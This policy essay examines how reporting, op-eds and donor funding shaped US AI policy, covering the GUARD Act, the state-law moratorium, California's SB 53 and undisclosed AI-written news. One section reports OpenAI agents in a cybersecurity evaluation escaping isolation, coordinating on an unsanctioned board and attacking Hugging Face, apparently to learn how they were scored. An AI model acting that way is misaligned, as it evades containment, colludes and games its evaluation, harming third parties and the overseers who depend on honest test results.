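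The evidence is weaker for the bill that followed. In September, Hawley's subcommittee heard from parents whose children had harmed themselves after talking to chatbots. By 14 October he was circulating a draft bill, which Axios' *Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill* (2025) links to that hearing and to similar bills gaining momentum around the country. He introduced it on 28 October as the GUARD Act, with parents present. His office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) mentions neither Reuters nor Meta, though Senator Katie Britt mentioned chatbots having "sensual conversations with minors".

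The bill's text also fits the parents' cases better than it fits the leaked rules. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would require chatbot companies to verify every user's age, and would bar minors from AI companions, meaning chatbots designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. Chatbots would have to state that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes. A company could be fined up to $100,000 for recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages suicide or risks drawing minors into "sexually explicit conduct".

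Federal law defines that last phrase narrowly, as real or simulated sexual acts and the like. A chatbot that admired a child's body, as Meta's rules allowed, would probably not meet the definition, although the ban on companions might still cover it. If the senators had written the bill mainly in response to Reuters, they would probably have made the criminal clause cover what Reuters had found.

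The Reuters investigation probably helped the bill by adding to the pressure, but senators might have introduced something similar without it. Parents were already suing chatbot companies. In June, two months before the Reuters story, one of those parents, Megan Garcia, had written to lawmakers about her son's death.

The legislative response slowed as the steps became more demanding. The inquiry came one day after the story, and the bill about eleven weeks after it. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, more than eight months after the story, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. PYMNTS reported on 4 May that the Senate had not scheduled a floor vote, in *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026). Walgrave and Van Aelst would expect this pattern, in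 which symbolic responses come quickly and substantial ones slowly.

Other committees and the states also took up the subject. On 5 August 2026, the day *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reported on a vote about children's online safety, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a separate CHATBOT Act. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists Brian Schatz, the first signatory of the August 2025 letter, as a co-author of the revised text. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, complained that there were by then nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. Ambrose, at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, blames a habit of passing laws to "protect the children" whenever a new technology appears. If such a habit exists, many of these bills would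 have been introduced without the Reuters reporting.

A think tank might learn more from a smaller publication in the same case, which shows how a memorable number can reach a senator's speech without its source and lose some accuracy. In July 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, published a survey finding that nearly three in four teenagers had used AI companions. The senators' August letter opens with a figure of over 70 per cent and cites the survey. In October, Hawley said that more than 70 per cent of American children were using these products. He gave no source and said "children" instead of "teenagers".

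### Dario Amodei and the ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposed the ban in a New York Times op-ed on 5 June. He called it "far too blunt an instrument" and asked instead for a federal transparency standard for AI companies, according to LeadingAge Ohio's *Anthropic CEO Says Proposed 10-year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

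The op-ed came before the vote, but at least two Democratic senators had already opposed the ban. On 3 June, Senator Jeff Merkley told the Senate that a "shocking" ban was buried nearly 300 pages into the bill, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *AI Civil Rights Act* (Merkley, 2025). The same day, Senator Ed Markey promised to raise a point of order against the ban, according to his office's *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, was the senator who mattered most.

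The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists the campaign's events by date. On 18 June Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, and Blackburn held a discussion with the attorneys general of their two states. A week later, new language in the bill still forced states to choose between enforcing their AI laws and taking their share of $42 billion in federal broadband money. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 attorneys general opposed the ban, as did organisations from the Heritage Foundation to the Center for American Progress. The account, which is Cantwell's own, gives her a large part and doesn't mention Amodei.

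Blackburn and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, agreed on a five-year version of the ban, with exemptions for some state laws on child safety and on copying musicians' voices. The committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* collects the objections that followed. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a loophole would still expose many of the supposedly exempt laws to the ban. Blackburn then abandoned the deal. TIME (2025) attributes her decision to loud criticism, especially from people who work on children's online safety, and says that the ban became politically untenable without her vote.

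Her own explanation also suggests this. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, she said the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections. Some Republicans objected for more local reasons. Axios (2025) reported that they valued their states' existing AI rules and did not want to risk the broadband grants.

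The Senate adopted nothing distinctive from Amodei's op-ed. Its amendment deleted the ban, as every opponent wanted, but did not create the transparency standard he had proposed in its place. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) lists many people whom supporters and opponents credited or blamed, including Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Megan Garcia, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and a teachers' union leader. Amodei is not among them. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, Senator Bernie Sanders did cite Amodei during these weeks, but for a prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

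The vote would very probably have gone the same way without the op-ed. Despite the 99–1 margin, the outcome was in doubt until the last night. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support, and he joined the majority only after it failed. A small influence on Blackburn could have been decisive, but the evidence suggests that child-safety groups, musicians and state officials were the ones who influenced her.

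The op-ed may still have helped in a way that left no record. At a hearing in May, Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz how hard it would be to comply with 50 sets of state rules. After the op-ed appeared on 5 June, opponents of the ban could answer that Amodei, the head of a rival company, disagreed. But they could not present him as neutral. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that the regulation he wanted would protect Anthropic from competition.

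Efforts to override state AI laws continued after the vote. In March 2026 Senator Blackburn herself released a draft that her office said would create "one rulebook" for AI, this time with federal protections for children and artists. This is consistent with what she said in 2025 and suggests that she had objected to the lack of federal protections rather than to federal control.

### A proposal in TIME and California's SB 53

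In October 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in TIME. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had criticised the company for opposing SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. Ball, who later worked in the White House, had criticised the bill. Their joint proposal was therefore a sign of where a compromise might lie.

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 about two weeks earlier and announced that a group of academics would advise on what should come next. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025, after the article appeared. Newsom signed it on 29 September. The next table compares the article's four proposals with both bills.

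| Ball and Kokotajlo (October 2024) | SB 53 (signed September 2025) | SB 1047 (vetoed September 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the public when a model in development reaches a major new capability | Large developers send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally; the public does not see them | No close equivalent |
| Publish the goals and behaviour a model is trained to have | No equivalent | No equivalent |
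| Publish the argument that a model is safe, and its possible risks | Large developers publish a safety framework, and summaries of their risk assessments with each new model | Developers publish an edited version of their safety plan |
| Protect whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on serious risks | Protects employees more broadly |

The law adopted one of the four proposals more or less directly and two in part. But SB 1047 had already included the whistleblower protections and a version of the published safety plan, and several AI companies had promised in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The article's most distinctive proposals had the least success. California does not require companies to publish how they intend their models to behave, and reports on models not yet released go to a state office.

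SB 53 also contains rules that the article did not propose, such as a duty to report serious safety incidents, and SB 1047 had a version of that duty too. The earlier bill explains most of the similarities between the article and SB 53 better than the article's influence does, though a reader who compared only the article and the law could easily credit the article.

Wiener's first detailed version of SB 53, in February 2025, covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He added the main transparency rules in July, after Newsom's advisers had published a report recommending more transparency. The law's introductory findings cite the advisers, not the TIME article. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the obvious next step for Wiener was to drop the parts Newsom disliked and keep the rest. California would probably have passed a similar law without the article.

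Ball and Kokotajlo may have made that step easier by showing that a critic of SB 1047 could accept transparency rules. Drafts and emails from Wiener's office or the governor's advisers could show whether they used the article this way. If an adviser had circulated it in November 2024, for example, the article would deserve more credit than the text of the law suggests.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

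In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They appeared to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

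No journalist or think tank had to persuade editors that this was news. Officials could also have learned about the event from the two companies or from METR, so the effect of the coverage is hard to separate from that of the event itself.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Three months earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should have the power to block dangerous AI. At the time, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described Anthropic's ideas on regulation and economic disruption as going "far beyond anything currently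 under serious consideration in Washington".

Negotiators had several sources for the idea of a power to block models, and Amodei's essay may only have reminded them of it. In 2023, for example, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed that companies should need a licence to develop advanced AI. The break-in fell between the essay and the draft, so the timing also fits a larger role for the essay. Defenders of op-eds would expect that the break-in made action urgent and negotiators then took the remedy from Amodei.

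They had another reason to write a bill. AI companies have long wanted federal law to replace state rules, and after the 99–1 vote it was clear that Congress would want some protection in return. The power to block models may have been part of that bargain. The timing fits the break-in as a cause, but that is weak evidence. The bill is also still a draft under negotiation, so it doesn't yet count as a decision.

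The link is much clearer in court. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state could not have brought this claim without the attack. A state can also sue under existing law, whereas Congress would have to pass a new one.

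### What each kind of publication achieved

| Publication or event, and what followed | Came first? | Specific content? | Named? | Likely anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters investigation, Senate inquiry into Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reuters investigation, GUARD Act | Yes | In part | Not directly | Quite possibly |
| Amodei's op-ed, 99–1 vote | After the opposition began | No | No | Very probably |
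| Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, SB 53 | Yes, but after SB 1047 | In part | No | Probably |
| Hugging Face break-in, Senate draft | Yes | It contained no remedy | Unclear | Uncertain |
| Hugging Face break-in, California's lawsuit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Reuters had the most influence because it reported a fact that nobody else had. Meta changed its rules, and a Senate subcommittee opened an inquiry that would have had no subject without the report. Amodei joined an argument that senators, governors and parents were already having, and the clearest result of his op-ed was to put his own position on the record. Ball and Kokotajlo proposed remedies in enough detail for a legislator to copy, but most of what California adopted was already in circulation.

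The break-in gave officials a new problem to deal with, but it didn't determine how they should respond. METR's findings show one way researchers can contribute after such an event, because anyone arguing about safeguards now needed to know how the agents had escaped their isolation and why they had attacked.

The Meta case suggests that a chip researcher might achieve more by helping an investigative reporter trace smuggled chips than by writing an op-ed, but would still need a separate article or memo to argue for location checks.

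### Why famous cases mislead

All four cases are well known, and articles tend to become well known when government action follows them. Suppose American outlets publish 1,000 op-eds on AI policy in a year, and for one in twenty, the government happens to do what the author wanted within six months. That would produce 50 apparent successes and 950 forgotten op-eds, even if no official had read any of them.

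Some op-eds that failed to change policy are easy to find. Buchanan and Pottinger's op-ed against selling H200 chips to China had a prominent author, a famous outlet and good timing, but the Commerce Department eased its licensing rule for those chips the next month.

Studying only famous cases can also miss successes. If a company drops a plan because it expects bad press, there is no bill or vote to study. Meta changed its rules before the Reuters story ran, and this is known only because Reuters went on to publish. A private memo that changes a regulation may never become public.

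A fairer test would follow a random sample of articles on AI policy for two years, whether or not anything happened. A second study could start with a list of decisions, including proposals that officials rejected, and ask the people responsible what they had read before deciding. Both would find far more cases in which publication changed nothing, and they would give think tanks a much better idea of how often it changes a decision.

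## Who pays for AI coverage and commentary, and what that does to its credibility

All three views depend on readers taking an outlet's decision to publish as a sign of quality. On the first view, congressional staff see a week of front-page stories and conclude that a problem deserves a hearing. On the second, officials take a researcher's call partly because several editors have accepted their work. Publication matters less on the third view, but an official who recruits an author still wants the argument to look independent. Readers have a reason to trust that sign less if someone with a stake in AI policy paid for the article or the reporter.

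How much donor funding lowers a story's credibility depends on whether the money changed what the editor would print. Suppose an outlet prints 60 per cent of the strong AI stories its reporters propose and 10 per cent of the weak ones. Publication then multiplies the odds that a story is strong by six (60 ÷ 10). Now suppose a donor pays the reporter's salary and the outlet, which gets the work free, prints 80 per cent of the strong stories and 40 per cent of the weak ones. Publication now only doubles the odds, whatever the donor's politics.

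A donor can also affect the agenda by paying for an extra AI reporter. The outlet will probably run more stories about AI, even if its own editors make every decision about them.

### Fellowships from critics of AI companies

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which started in 2022, pays early-career reporters to cover AI inside established newsrooms. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) lists Bloomberg, TIME, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times among the outlets Tarbell has supported. Tarbell's donors include the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of AI, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation with ties to Anthropic.

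In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. A Tarbell fellow wrote the story, and one of the nonprofits in it was the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. By Tani's account, it objected to who had paid for the reporting rather than to the reporting itself. NBC then quietly added a disclosure.

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that a strict firewall separates its funding from its fellows' work, and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering it. Coefficient Giving also said it had no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows answer to newsroom editors. Some of the fellows' stories have been positive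 about AI, and some have criticised Anthropic.

The firewall is a good answer to the fear that donors dictate articles, but a weaker one to concerns about selection, because Tarbell still chooses the fellows and its donors chose to pay for coverage of AI rather than, for example, hospitals. A young reporter who hopes for another grant may also guess what donors like without being told.

These doubts matter less for the NBC story than they would for an op-ed. Readers can check whether OpenAI made the threats, no matter who paid the reporter. With an op-ed, they have to trust the author's judgement about what the facts mean and which ones to leave out, and this is much harder to check.

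OpenAI's allies see a commercial motive as well as an ideological one, since Anthropic competes with OpenAI. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), a Washington Examiner investigation, reports that Anthropic's allies back organisations that publish warnings about AI. Readers would want to know about this backing, as they would about OpenAI's grants, though it does not make the warnings false.

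Finding a neutral judge is difficult. Semafor, which published Tani's article, had itself briefly employed a Tarbell fellow. A leading thinker on media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### OpenAI's money for newsrooms

OpenAI gives money to news organisations too. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, it has promised the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms, another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years. A 2023 deal provided $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, and led to direct grants for 31 local organisations. OpenAI also supports a fellowship programme at big regional papers, including The Philadelphia Inquirer and The Seattle Times.

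Axios itself has a deal with OpenAI, which it disclosed at the end of the article. OpenAI can use part of Axios's archive and in return helps pay for new local editions in cities such as Pittsburgh and Kansas City. Axios covers OpenAI closely and says it keeps its editorial independence.

These grants mostly pay for tools, training and expansion, so OpenAI is less connected to any particular AI story than Tarbell's donors are. But a local newsroom that relies on the money might hesitate to investigate OpenAI. OpenAI calls the partnerships part of its mission and says it does not need them commercially.

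Other publishers have a financial reason to be hostile to OpenAI. The New York Times is suing the company for copyright infringement, as are eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital. A reader who allows for favorable bias in Axios's coverage of OpenAI because of their licensing deal should also allow for some unfavorable bias in the Times's coverage because of its lawsuit.

### Grants for policy research

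Companies also pay for the research behind op-eds. Brookings' *BI FY25 2nd half Contributor Update* (2026) lists Google's charitable arm and Amazon among donors of $500,000 to $999,999. Brookings does not let corporations give anonymously. It also says it knows of no reason a House of Representatives disclosure rule would require it to name its anonymous donors.

OpenAI has gone further and tied grants to its own policy paper. *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, set out the company's ideas for spreading the benefits of AI and offered research grants of up to $100,000 for work that built on them. In *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial*, the critic Salvaggio (2026) objected that OpenAI had promised the paper as the start of a conversation but also used it to commit to funding research that would advance the company's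 proposals.

OpenAI announced the winners in August in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Fourteen projects, chosen from more than 400 applicants, will share $1 million and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Chalfant points out in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (2026) that the American recipients come from across the political spectrum. The American Enterprise Institute will study AI and jobs with the more liberal Urban Institute, and the Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that workers can take from job to job.

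An average of about $71,000 in cash per project is unlikely to buy a large think tank's opinions, and OpenAI says it wants its own assumptions challenged. Some of the projects could lead to demands on AI companies. For example, the Institute for Security and Technology will work out how to detect AI systems that are improving themselves without control and when to raise the alarm.

The grants probably influence which questions get studied more than what the studies conclude. None of the fourteen summaries mentions licences for AI developers or companies' liability for harm, although Congress and the courts were dealing with both subjects in 2026. A think tank can reach its conclusions honestly and still spend six months on a question that a company preferred. Safety donors can also influence the choice of questions by paying for work on catastrophe rather than on discrimination in hiring.

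Readers of an op-ed will rarely know about this funding. They see the author's name and employer, but would have to look up the employer's donors. If a company that sells chip-tracking technology had paid for the report on location checks, readers of a 750-word article about it might never find out.

### When the funding becomes the story

Rich found that think tanks can lose credibility by chasing publicity. Unwanted publicity can also damage their credibility. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a group that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", was funding fellows who worked on AI in Democratic Senate offices. Tani writes that supporters of faster AI development were trying to draw attention to such influence, which they thought Democratic staff did not always recognise.

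A fellow in a senator's office has better access than almost any op-ed could provide. But that access depends on the senator's willingness to defend the arrangement, which is harder once a newspaper presents the fellow as a donor's representative. It is unclear whether any office turned a fellow away because of the coverage. Politico's stories bothered Open Philanthropy, and by late 2025 it had hired more people with experience in political communications and changed its name.

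The same thing could happen to a think tank with industry money. A committee that invited an AEI scholar to testify about AI and jobs might face questions about the OpenAI grant. AEI would be in a stronger position if it had already told the committee about the grant.

### A news site without reporters

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. The email contained loaded questions and offered only a written interview. Calvin sent it to Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes what Johnston found.

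Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months, with no bylines or named editors. Its public code included a form for entering background information and a button labelled "Generate Story Draft". Other fields referred to an "AI interviewer". Software then reviewed each draft, and someone appears to have approved or rejected its corrections. The median time from the first correction to the last was 44 seconds, and Acutus published the article about ten seconds later. It published 42 of the articles even though the reviewing software had marked them as needing revision.

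Johnston also ran the articles through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It classed 69 per cent as entirely AI-written, 28 per cent as partly AI-written, and three articles as human-written. At least one real person had cooperated, a Harvard Business School professor who wrote that he was pleased to share his thoughts with "independent journalists". The campaign group PauseAI says in *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* that it received an email from Michael Chen in February.

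The evidence about who paid for the site is much weaker. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its major donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The next table shows how Johnston connects the super PAC to Acutus.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote most of the articles | The site's code, its public database and the detector's results | Shown |
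| Michael Chen was software | No trace of such a reporter, an email the detector flagged, and the "AI interviewer" in the code | Very likely |
| Novus Public Affairs, a public relations firm, ran the site | Its president wrote or shared two of only four posts on X that linked to Acutus; articles quoted him and favoured the firm's clients | Circumstantial |
| Leading the Future paid for the site | Novus lists the consulting firm Targeted Victory as a client, and that firm's chief executive co-founded the super PAC; both made similar arguments about AI | Inferred, with no record of a payment |
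| OpenAI was involved | Its president helps to fund the super PAC | Inferred |

The whole chain may be doubtful even if each step is plausible. If each of the last three claims were 70 per cent likely, given the one before, all three would be true only about a third of the time. Only about 15 per cent of the site's articles were about AI. The rest covered subjects such as drug prices and Senate races, so Novus could have run the site for other clients or for itself. Futurism called the connection "not a smoking gun".

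Johnston has a stake too. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* identifies The Midas Project as an AI safety nonprofit, and Johnston says the same political network targeted him personally. He is careful in places, writing "If I'm right" before his main accusation, but in his headline he writes that the super PAC "appears to be funding" the site.

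Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future both distanced themselves from Acutus, and that the site had published nothing new since the story broke. OpenAI's broader statement of 1 June, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), said the company had never given money to a super PAC, did not direct Leading the Future and could not see into its operations. It said Brockman supported the group in a personal capacity. The statement criticised groups that hide whom they represent, but did not mention Acutus.

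Acutus had almost no readers, so it failed as persuasion, but its operators may have been hoping to reach AI systems instead. Johnston found files that invited AI systems to read the site and described it as independent journalism. A congressional aide who asked a chatbot about an AI bill could in principle receive claims from an Acutus article without seeing the site, though nobody has shown that this happened.

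### Paid videos about China

Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, used a more conventional method. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that amplified the group's messages about China. WIRED learned of the campaign when one of the agencies invited Lorenz to take part. The longest extracts from the investigation outside WIRED appear in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from The Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that opposes the network.

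The group gave influencers sample lines, including a warning that China could obtain personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs. This warning adapts the competition frame from the chip debate for parents. Two influencers who posted about keeping AI development in America labelled their videos as advertisements but did not name the advertiser, so viewers could not tell who had paid.

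The lowest price that Coppock and colleagues heard for an op-ed was also $5,000. With a video, the sponsor avoids both an editor, who might reject the piece or ask for evidence, and a byline, which tells readers where the author works.

The press release shows how claims about funding can become stronger when repeated. It says The Midas Project's research "exposed" Leading the Future as the group behind Acutus, but Johnston had written only that it may have been. It also calls the network "OpenAI, Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz-funded". An account published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu lists Andreessen Horowitz as a donor to Leading the Future, but it names Brockman and Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale rather than their companies, and OpenAI denies giving money to super PACs. The difference matters because a company's president may want something the company does not.

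Opponents of these groups also have a network. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards. According to the account from Lieu's office, Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, and Leading the Future had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Public First Action does not disclose its donors. A spokesman said Anthropic's gift could pay only for public education.

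Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts both sides together and finds that AI companies, executives and investors, including OpenAI and Anthropic, gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterm elections. The total includes nonprofits as well as super PACs, so the mention of OpenAI does not necessarily contradict the company's denial.

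### What "narrative capture" means

The AI industry may gain more from having everyone adopt its description of AI than from any single article, so its critics worry about narrative capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) contains the most systematic attempt to document it, as part of a wider study of how companies bend regulation to their own benefit.

The researchers drew up a list of 27 methods, from lobbying and hiring former officials to exaggerating what AI can do. One of their five categories covers attempts to shape research and public discussion, including by government officials who repeat the industry's position while playing down others. They then read 100 news articles, 25 they collected themselves and 75 from Reuters, mostly published around three international AI summits. Two people labelled each article separately and then settled their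 differences.

They found 249 instances of the 27 methods. In 49 articles, they also found an argument that they thought was used to justify industry influence. The most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of all the articles, followed by complaints about red tape, in 15 per cent.

These figures depend heavily on judgement. Before discussion, the two readers had chosen exactly the same methods for only 21 articles, and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles also mattered, as lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of those the researchers had collected and 3 per cent of those from Reuters. The study excluded opinion pieces, so it provides no direct evidence about op-eds. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to have measured whether any of these methods changed a regulation.

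The idea of narrative capture is also hard to apply fairly. An official who has studied a rule and concluded that it would slow innovation may sound the same as one who has accepted the industry's account without thinking. To tell persuasion from capture, a researcher would need to know how each official formed the opinion. The paper also looks only at companies and the governments that help them, but it would also be narrative capture if safety donors made loss of control the normal way to describe AI.

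Companies can influence the news without paying for it. Birhane and colleagues cite Barakat's 2024 analysis of AI coverage in The New York Times, in which 67 per cent of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society groups. Reporters call the people who build AI because those people know the subject and are easy to reach, much as Bennett described reporters relying on officials. Quoting them so often may promote the industry's framing of AI more than its grants do.

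### Op-eds written with AI

A byline may conceal the use of AI as well as funding. In August 2026 the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the US treasury secretary in a Wall Street Journal op-ed. When readers suspected that AI had written it, he confirmed that he had used AI, saying "I write everything using AI now" (Stein, 2026, *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller's WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*). The paper's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, called AI a "fact of modern life" and saw no need for a disclosure, since the article expressed Druckenmiller's genuine opinion (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing*).

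Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, measured how common this had become. They ran Pangram on 44,803 opinion articles published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged 0.1 per cent of the articles from 2022 and 3.4 per cent of those from 2025. The next table compares opinion articles with other articles in the same papers for June to September 2025.

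| Newspaper | Opinion articles flagged (%) | Other articles flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 5.51 | 0.55 |
| The Wall Street Journal | 4.99 | 0.74 |
| The New York Times | 2.94 | 1.80 |
| All three | 4.56 | 0.71 |

Guest authors, including politicians, executives and scientists, accounted for most of the flagged opinion articles, and experienced columnists for almost none. Science and technology had the highest rate of flagged articles of any subject, at 9 per cent in 2025, so op-eds about AI may be among those most likely to be flagged.

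The detector's mistakes cannot explain many of these results. It flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, when few authors could have used AI writing tools. At that rate, it would wrongly flag three or four of the 3,420 opinion articles from the summer of 2025, but it flagged about 156. However, it labelled most of those 156 as a mixture of human and AI writing, and it cannot distinguish a light AI edit from an AI draft that the author barely read.

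This study also has funders with a stake in its subject. Some of its authors work for Pangram's maker, which benefits from evidence that undisclosed AI writing is common. Open Philanthropy, which also backed Tarbell, paid for part of the research. The results from before December 2022 are useful partly because they let readers judge the detector without relying on its maker's word.

Op-ed authors had help from think tank editors and public relations firms long before AI. An AI draft that the author has checked is not obviously less honest than a draft by an unnamed assistant. The greater danger is factual error. When Russell and colleagues checked 100 news articles that a detector had classed as AI-written, 41 contained at least one invented claim, compared with 5 of 100 classed as human-written. Those were news articles rather than op-eds, and the rate may be lower at a paper such as The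 New York Times, which asks guest authors to give a source for every factual claim.

AI also makes it easy to submit an article to every newspaper in the country. If submissions multiply and editors have no extra time to read them, acceptance may depend even more on whether the editor recognises the author's name. That would favour well-known think tanks and make it harder for an unknown researcher to get a first article published.

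### Whether disclosure restores trust

Most people who worry about funding recommend disclosure. No experiment seems to have tested how disclosing a funder changes readers' reactions to commentary about AI, so the closest evidence comes from studies of labels on AI-written text. In the research that Russell and colleagues review, readers find an article less credible when it is labeled as AI-written, but the label often doesn't make the text less persuasive.

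If funding labels work the same way, they will not restore trust. An outlet that disclosed a grant would lose some credibility, while its readers would be nearly as likely to accept the argument. Each outlet would then have a reason not to disclose unless its competitors did too. But withholding the information is risky, because the funding may come out later. NBC's disclosure followed a complaint, and probably drew more attention for that reason than it would have on the day of publication.

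Disclosing funding is still worthwhile even if most readers ignore it, because it helps people who check, such as a committee aide choosing witnesses or a reporter looking for a second opinion. The next table compares the main funding arrangements by who controls the content and what the audience can find out.

| Money from | What it pays for | Who controls the content | What the audience can find out |
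|---|---|---|---|
| Safety donors, through Tarbell | Reporters covering AI | The newsroom's editors | NBC added a note after a complaint |
| OpenAI, to newsrooms | Tools, training and local expansion | The newsroom's editors | Axios disclosed its own deal in the article |
| OpenAI, to think tanks | Research projects that OpenAI selected | The think tanks | OpenAI published a list of the grants |
| Amazon and Google, to Brookings | Support for Brookings | Brookings | Brookings publishes a list of donors |
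| Build American AI | Influencers' videos | Influencers, using the sponsor's messages | Two videos had an advertising label but no sponsor's name |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | Public education about AI policy | Public First Action | Anthropic announced its gift; the group does not name its donors |

By this standard, Tarbell's fellowships and OpenAI's support for newsrooms deserve about the same treatment. Both leave decisions to editors, and both give the newsroom something it would miss if the support ended. The influencer campaign ranks below them because the sponsor supplied the message and viewers could not tell who the sponsor was. Acutus would rank lower still, whoever paid for it, because it invented its reporter and told readers it was independent. Public First Action's refusal to name its donors deserves the same criticism that its allies would make of an industry group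 that did this.

Opinion editors could help by asking every outside author to name who paid for their work on the subject in the past two years, and printing the answer beside the byline. The chip researcher's disclosure might be one sentence naming a chipmaker or a safety foundation. Some readers would trust the article less, but the researcher's opponents could no longer present the funding as a discovery just before the hearing.
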